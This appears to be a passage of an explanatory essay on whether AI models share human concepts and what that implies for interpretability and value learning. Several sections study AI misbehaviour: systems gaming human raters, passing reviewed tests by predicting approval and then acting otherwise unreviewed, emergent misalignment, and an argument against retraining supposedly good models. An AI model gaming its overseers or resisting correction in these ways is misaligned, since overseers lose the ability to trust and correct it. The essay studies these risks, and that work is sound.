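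This is good evidence for human-compatibility in chess, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. It is equally good evidence for the convergent abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero has the same rules and goal as human players. The match with human concepts also didn't improve steadily. As AlphaZero got stronger, threats, as measured by the conventional chess program Stockfish, first became easier to recover from its representations and then harder.

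AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have useful concepts that human players lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for these concepts. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with irrelevant information removed, and represents it as a vector.

To find candidate vectors, they used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero examines before it moves. They compared the activations along its preferred line of play with those along worse lines. For each comparison, they looked for a vector with few large entries whose dot product with the activations was higher on the preferred line at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the condition.

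Schut and colleagues used two tests to filter out most concepts that were useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept could be learned, they showed another AI system example positions and measured whether it then played similar positions better. They also required the concept to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In two late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than activations from grandmasters' games, even though the raw positions spanned fewer. This is a rough sign of extra knowledge, but the difference might also arise because a network trained on its own games distinguishes familiar positions more finely.

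Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as manoeuvres across the whole board, but say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

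Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small, and a before-and-after comparison of four people can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles.

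The result weakens the fear that people can't learn concepts they don't already have. It also shows that people can learn a concept from examples without a good name for it. However, the new concepts may not have been very alien. Schut and colleagues say that these concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, which sounds more like refining human concepts than replacing them.

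The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another learner had already picked up. The students were also among the best chess players alive, and in chess it is easy to check whether an unfamiliar plan is good by playing on. In a field where people couldn't check the results, they would find it much harder to tell whether they had learned a model's unfamiliar concept correctly.

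### Labels that fit only ordinary inputs

A label can be right on nearly every input that a researcher examines and still fail elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues found an example when they probed AlphaZero for Stockfish's overall score of a position. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network had probably taken the coming capture into account, which this Stockfish score did not. The label "Stockfish's score" is therefore reasonable on ordinary positions but misleading when a queen is about to be captured.

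The usual tests of a feature's label can miss failures on unusual text. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. If the passages come from ordinary text, a high score is weak evidence that the label holds for other kinds of text. A better check is to test the label on a kind of input that wasn't used to write it, but a drop in accuracy there can be hard to interpret.

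In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a 270-million-parameter chess-playing language model using standard chess positions, then tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But probes trained only on Chess960 positions reached just 72.5%, so the original probes may have transferred well to positions that were harder to classify. It is difficult to tell with only 40 positions per concept.

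They also found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later layers, which they describe as increasingly alien. These layers might instead hold mainly what the model needs to choose its move. In AlphaZero, by contrast, most concepts became readable by about the middle of the network and stayed readable.

Searching for inputs that activate a feature as strongly as possible is a harsher test. Ordinary image classifiers often fail it, as adversarial images and model metamers show. Almost any label will fail somewhere if the search is pushed far enough, so it helps to record how far the search had to move from ordinary inputs before the label failed.

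Neither check shows whether the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes as the label predicts, as in the swap from "spider" to "ant".

Even a successful intervention can have another explanation. The "ant" direction might have partly encoded the number 6, in which case the swap would have supplied the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping both intermediate concepts and answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model computed the animal before the number of legs.

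### What researchers may assume

If only convergence holds, a feature that recurs in independently trained models probably reflects their data or the world rather than an accident of training. Researchers who have worked out what the feature does in one model could fit a map to a second model and start from the same description there. They would still have to repeat the checks on unusual inputs. If the weaker convergent hypothesis is right, they should also repeat them after a change of training objective.

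A feature that models share may not have a human name. Researchers might have to describe it by its examples and effects, and train experts to recognise it, as Schut and colleagues did. A probe for a human concept might only approximate the concept the model uses. As models get larger, their representations could also become more similar to one another but harder for people to interpret.

If human-compatibility holds too, researchers can start from a list of human concepts and expect to find most of them in a generally capable model that has seen the relevant data. If they failed to find one, they would have reason to try a better probe before concluding that the concept is absent. The evidence supports this approach for broad categories such as "animal" and for many chess concepts, but much less for the exact boundaries of concepts.

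A human name for a feature is a starting hypothesis, because a model can contain a concept without using it for the task at hand. For example, fitting a probe for deception and testing it by intervention would be a safer way to check a model for deception than looking for a feature with that name in an autoencoder.

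## What the evidence permits in value learning

Value learning means training a system to infer from people's choices, ratings or instructions what they want, and then to act on it. It requires the model to have the concepts that people's wishes are about and to use them when choosing what to do, whereas interpretability requires people to understand the model's concepts. In two posts from 2020, Wentworth explained why value learning is hard and how shared concepts might make it easier.

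### Caring about things nobody observes

*The Pointers Problem* begins with the fact that people care about the world, not only about what reaches their senses. A mother wants her children to be happy, not just to look happy in the photographs they send. Their happiness is a latent variable in her model of the world, like the latents in the theorem about Alice and Bob. She infers it from what she sees and can be wrong about it.

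A system that learns from people's judgments has access only to their estimates. In one of the post's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't make it obvious, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. When mass graves appear, usually in pictures of news reports, the person ranks the world low, so the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

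Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve this. They can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern one. Watching what people do doesn't reveal all their values either. Many people care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, so none of their choices shows how much they care.

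The system therefore must identify what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to "happy" in the mother's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes nothing corresponds to what a person cares about, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. A system that adopts that person's model will predict badly, while a system with a better model will have no variable for the ghosts' happiness.

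"Tree" is more promising because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. If "tree" is a natural latent for both the person and the system, the person's version determines the system's and vice versa, so the system can treat the person's wish about trees as a wish about its own variable.

### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* describes how a system might come to pursue human values without special effort by its developers. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees, but someone would still have to specify which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks can't store that much detail. Some have a single neuron, or a simple direction in their activations, that responds to trees, which the post attributes to "tree" being a natural abstraction.

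The post argues that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that human values are one of the properties it summarises, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. If so, a network trained to predict the world might have a fairly simple representation of what people value.

In the second stage, developers train a system on human feedback and give it access to that network. Feedback is only a proxy for what people value, because raters reward what they notice. The system could score well by modelling the raters, including their mistakes, or by using the representation of human values that it already has. If the feedback is noisy enough, using that representation may score about as well and be easier to learn. But the data must be good enough to single out human values without revealing how the raters work. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

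He gave the first stage about a 70% chance, and the second a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, in line with his estimate of roughly 10% for the whole path in the short term. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that. He most expected the path to fail because developers would keep whichever systems appeared to work, and so select for appearing to work.

The post applies the 70% figure to a simple representation of human values, but Wentworth later said he had meant the inputs to those values, the things people care about. By then he had also raised the figure to at least 85%. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures.

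All of these numbers are personal judgments, and their exact sizes matter less than the distinction between values and the concepts they depend on. A system could have good concepts of family, freedom and happiness without having any single variable for how a person trades one off against another.

### Existence, selection and optimisation

The plan has three requirements:

| Requirement | How it could fail | What would test it |
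|---|---|---|
| The concept exists in the model | The model has no usable representation of "happy" | Probes and, less directly, other human–model alignment scores |
| Training or an engineer can pick it out | The system learns "looks happy to a rater" instead | Cases where the two concepts give different answers |
| It survives optimisation pressure | The system finds actions that score highly but that people would reject | Letting the system search, then asking people about what it found |

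Human–model alignment scores bear almost entirely on the first requirement, and even there, most of the evidence concerns concrete objects. THINGS, for example, contains images of objects but not of abstract concepts like honesty, so a network's success on it is little evidence about the network's moral concepts.

A linear probe helps somewhat with the second requirement, because it gives engineers a direction they could use as a target. But researchers fit the probe to people's answers, so it can learn "what people call happy" instead of "happy", just as a system trained on ratings can. Adversarial images test the third requirement for object concepts, and ordinary classifiers fail this test.

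### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts that even the first requirement will hold. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* traces most of their disagreement to this point. In its simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, human concepts can't be faithfully translated into a powerful system's own terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.

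The system then couldn't reliably follow an instruction as people meant it. If its goal were to keep humans alive, it would preserve whatever met its own definition of "human". Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate in such a world. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts.

Such a system could still pass many tests. While a person reviews each plan, the system only has to predict whether that person will accept it, which it might do well even with very strange concepts. When it acts without review, it has only its own model of what a person would accept, and nobody will correct its predictions if they are wrong.

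Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is more moderate than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts tied to what the system can do, and least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", since ease isn't a property of the environment and an AI may have nothing like effort. He thinks human values are heavily reflective. Wentworth also thinks many of them are, because people care about their own feelings and want some control over their own futures.

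One commenter answered that a system has to represent people's goals to predict people. That includes values people profess but don't live by, since these also affect what they say and do. Another thought he could learn what an intelligent alien finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy himself.

These replies are fairly convincing for language models, which learn largely by predicting what people write. Human minds are part of such a model's environment, so even a reflective human concept is something to predict. But this makes "good" a concept about people, like "what the French eat for breakfast". A model could represent it accurately without using it in its own decisions.

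The measurements only slightly support Yudkowsky's ordering. That support comes from the small comparison in which newer language models' word ratings did not improve significantly on emotion or animacy.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree about the second requirement. Neither expects current training methods to reliably point a system at a chosen concept, even if the system has that concept.

### Similar representations and learning from few examples

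If a learner represents things as people do, it should need fewer examples to learn what they mean. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derive a more surprising prediction. Suppose Alice describes a new object to Bob by telling him, again and again, which of two familiar objects it is closer to. If Bob's representation disagrees with hers on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer gives him only this many bits of useful information:

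C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With no disagreement, C is 1. At 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so Bob needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30% he needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are worthless to him. Above 50% they become useful again, because Bob can flip them if he knows that most are reversed for him. Performance should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, with the best results at very high or very low alignment.

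Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. Networks with high or low alignment to those judgments learned new categories from a few pictures better than networks in the middle, even after a correction for ImageNet accuracy. Some robustness tests showed the same U-shaped pattern. On natural photographs that fool most ImageNet networks, the five most aligned networks were right 60% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%.

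The left side of the curve may have a different cause from the one the theory proposes. The theory requires a learner that disagrees with people on most comparisons, but the experiment measured how far each network's alignment was from the average. A network can be far below average and still agree with people on most comparisons. All the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so how researchers built or trained particular families may explain part of the pattern.

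Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. Some networks with similarity structures very unlike those of humans still quickly learned new human categories, such as kinds of animals and vehicles. This is mildly good news for value learning, because a low alignment score doesn't mean that a network will be slow to learn what people mean.

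### Learning moral ratings

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) ran a more direct test in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate them from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities. People also judged how similar the actions were to one another.

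A simple learning program then had to find the highly rated actions. On each turn it chose one of several actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. It predicted each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using a fixed table of similarities between actions taken from a language model. A program that loses points for stealing sweets can therefore avoid stealing a bicycle without trying it first. After 1,000 turns with 25 of the actions, it had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

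The table gives the rank correlation, across language models, between the program's average reward and how closely its similarity table matched people's.

| Quality | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

More human-like similarities generally helped, especially on new actions. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

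The results on safety during learning are less consistent. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, programs whose similarities were more human-like chose badly rated actions slightly more often while learning, although their average reward was higher. A system could therefore do better on average and still do more harm while it learns.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the human similarities with a table based only on the length of each description. This lowered the program's average morality score from 80 to 44 and raised the number of badly rated actions it chose in 1,000 turns from 38 to 594. The length table did better when the reward was the length of the description. Human-like similarities therefore help because they suit the task, and a system learning human values has a particular reason to need them.

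But the human similarities may already reflect moral judgments. If people consider theft and fraud similar partly because both are wrong, a program given those similarities starts out with some information about wrongness. The result would then show that moral judgments affect how people group actions, and that language models have learned this from text. It would be weak evidence about whether another kind of learner would group actions the same way.

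Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models play the game directly. Most chose fewer than one immoral action on average, and alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.10). This is probably because developers had already trained these models on human preferences, which left little room for improvement. The test is also narrow, with 50 actions from one category of a moral dataset and ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States. No system could invent a new action that would score highly for the wrong reason.

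### Reading values from mistaken beliefs

A learner that shares a person's concepts about the world can still misread their values if it misjudges which concepts they are using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

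Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour by finding rewards that would make their actions close to optimal, given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with the person's simplified picture of the situation.

They tested both methods on small mazes in which some apparent obstacles had gaps. The simulated walker preferred one goal but didn't realise it could use the gaps, so it reached that goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently identified the wrong goal as the favourite, while the joint method identified the right one. When 100 people watched the same routes, their conclusions were much closer to the joint method's.

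The paper also gives an upper bound on how much a learner can lose on the real task by ignoring the person's picture of it. This bound is proportional to the largest mismatch between that picture and the real situation times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. In the worst case, a small misunderstanding can therefore matter a great deal when its consequences extend far into the future.

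The observer in the coffee example could have perfect concepts of buildings, doors and bakeries and still get Alice's values wrong, because it has no model of her mistake. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns summaries that work, so it doesn't provide a model of the particular errors people make. There were only two ways to see the gaps in the mazes, and researchers could easily write down both. In ordinary life, the learner would have to discover the possible misunderstandings itself.

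### What selection does to a small error

Suppose a system has learned a value that correlates at 0.9 with the true one over all available options. Both are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and together they follow a bivariate normal distribution. The average true value of options with a learned value of *u* is then:

E(true | learned = u) = 0.9 × u

If the system picks an option that scores 4 standard deviations above the mean, a score that only about one option in 32,000 reaches, its true value is 3.6 on average. The standard deviation around that average is √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44, so a very bad outcome is very unlikely. Choosing a higher-scoring option still helps, since one at 6 standard deviations would be worth 5.4 on average.

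The result depends on how the errors are distributed, which a correlation doesn't measure. Suppose instead that the learned value is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000. For the remaining one, it is too high or too low by 15.3 standard deviations of the true value, with equal probability and regardless of how good the option is. The variance of the error is then 0.001 × 15.3², or about 0.234, times the variance of the true value, so the correlation is again 1/√1.234, or about 0.9.

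Now suppose the system considers only options whose learned value is at least 4 standard deviations above average. In a million options, about 500 get there because the system badly overrates them. Only about 4 get there because they really are that good. The overrated options have an average true value of about 0, so the average for the whole group is roughly:

(500 × 0 + 4.4 × 4.6) / 504 ≈ 0.04

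With normal errors, the average for options above the same threshold would be 3.8. The correlation is the same in both cases, but almost all of the gain disappears in the second.

In this example, a system that selected hard enough would eventually find good options again, because the errors never exceed 15.3. Under a truly heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, a larger error is always possible. If such errors are independent of a normally distributed true value, the average true value of the selected options falls back towards 0 as selection becomes stronger.

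Rare errors are also hard to detect. Someone who checked 100 random options in the example would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. Human–model alignment scores have the same limitation because they are averages over ordinary items.

All of this assumes the system chooses from a fixed set of options. A system that can create new options may find regions where errors are more common than in any sample researchers have tested. But if people can recognise the overrated options and remove them, much of the gain returns. Which calculation is closer to reality depends on the tail of the error distribution, which neither Wynn and colleagues nor the studies of object concepts measured.

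### Natural and merely convergent goodness

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to moral concepts. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, acquired a fairly general concept of goodness in training. If that concept is natural, different training methods should lead to roughly the same one, and people could more safely let AI systems make important decisions. Withholding those decisions might even be risky, if people retrained good systems to serve narrower interests.

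If goodness is only convergent, models and people may agree in many ordinary cases because the models learned from human data under similar pressures. Further reinforcement learning could then change the concept, and strong optimisation could find the cases where it differs from the human one. The two possibilities look the same in everyday conversation. Developers who thought goodness was only convergent would have reason to repeat their tests after each round of training, limit how hard a system optimises for its moral judgments, and keep people in charge of unusual decisions.

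Research on emergent misalignment is some evidence that language models represent good and bad conduct in a general way. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. This would be surprising if the model represented each kind of misconduct separately. But a model could learn from human writing that various kinds of misconduct go together, so this result is compatible with either kind of goodness.

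A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that human moral instincts appear to be adaptations to life as an intelligent social primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Ideas like "good" could therefore be shared across human cultures but not by, say, intelligent insects that live in colonies of close relatives. On this account, goodness is convergent, but only under conditions that include a particular kind of social life. Language models have not lived that kind of life, although their training data contains many descriptions of it.

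Another commenter objected that instincts are not concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they have concepts of both egoism and altruism. Instincts determine what motivates someone, and concepts determine how they categorise the world. An intelligent insect could in principle understand human fairness without caring about it.

The objection is right, and it makes the first requirement easier to meet, because a system can represent human goodness without human instincts if it has enough evidence about people. But the objection also weakens the link between having the concept and acting on it. A skilled fraudster, for example, needs to understand honesty well. Evidence that a model shares the human concept of goodness, however strong, would not show whether that concept guides its choices.

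The evolutionary reply still matters for how far the concept of fairness extends. Human ideas of fairness developed among people who could recognise one another, remember favours and retaliate. It isn't obvious what these ideas imply for a system that can copy itself thousands of times, and people may disagree about it. In such cases a model's concept can't exactly match the human one, because the human concept doesn't yet give a definite answer.

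Researchers could learn more by testing whether a model's moral concepts stay accurate when used to select actions. They could use the model's moral score to choose the best of 10 proposed actions, then the best of 1,000, and have people who don't know the scores rate the winners after careful study. If the score correlated at 0.9 with those ratings and the errors were normal, the best of 10 should average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean rating, and the best of 1,000 about 2.9. If the ratings levelled off or fell as the search widened, the errors would have a dangerously heavy tail. Repeating the test with models trained on different data and objectives would show whether they fail on the same actions. Checking one model against another could catch failures specific to each, but people would have to find the shared ones.
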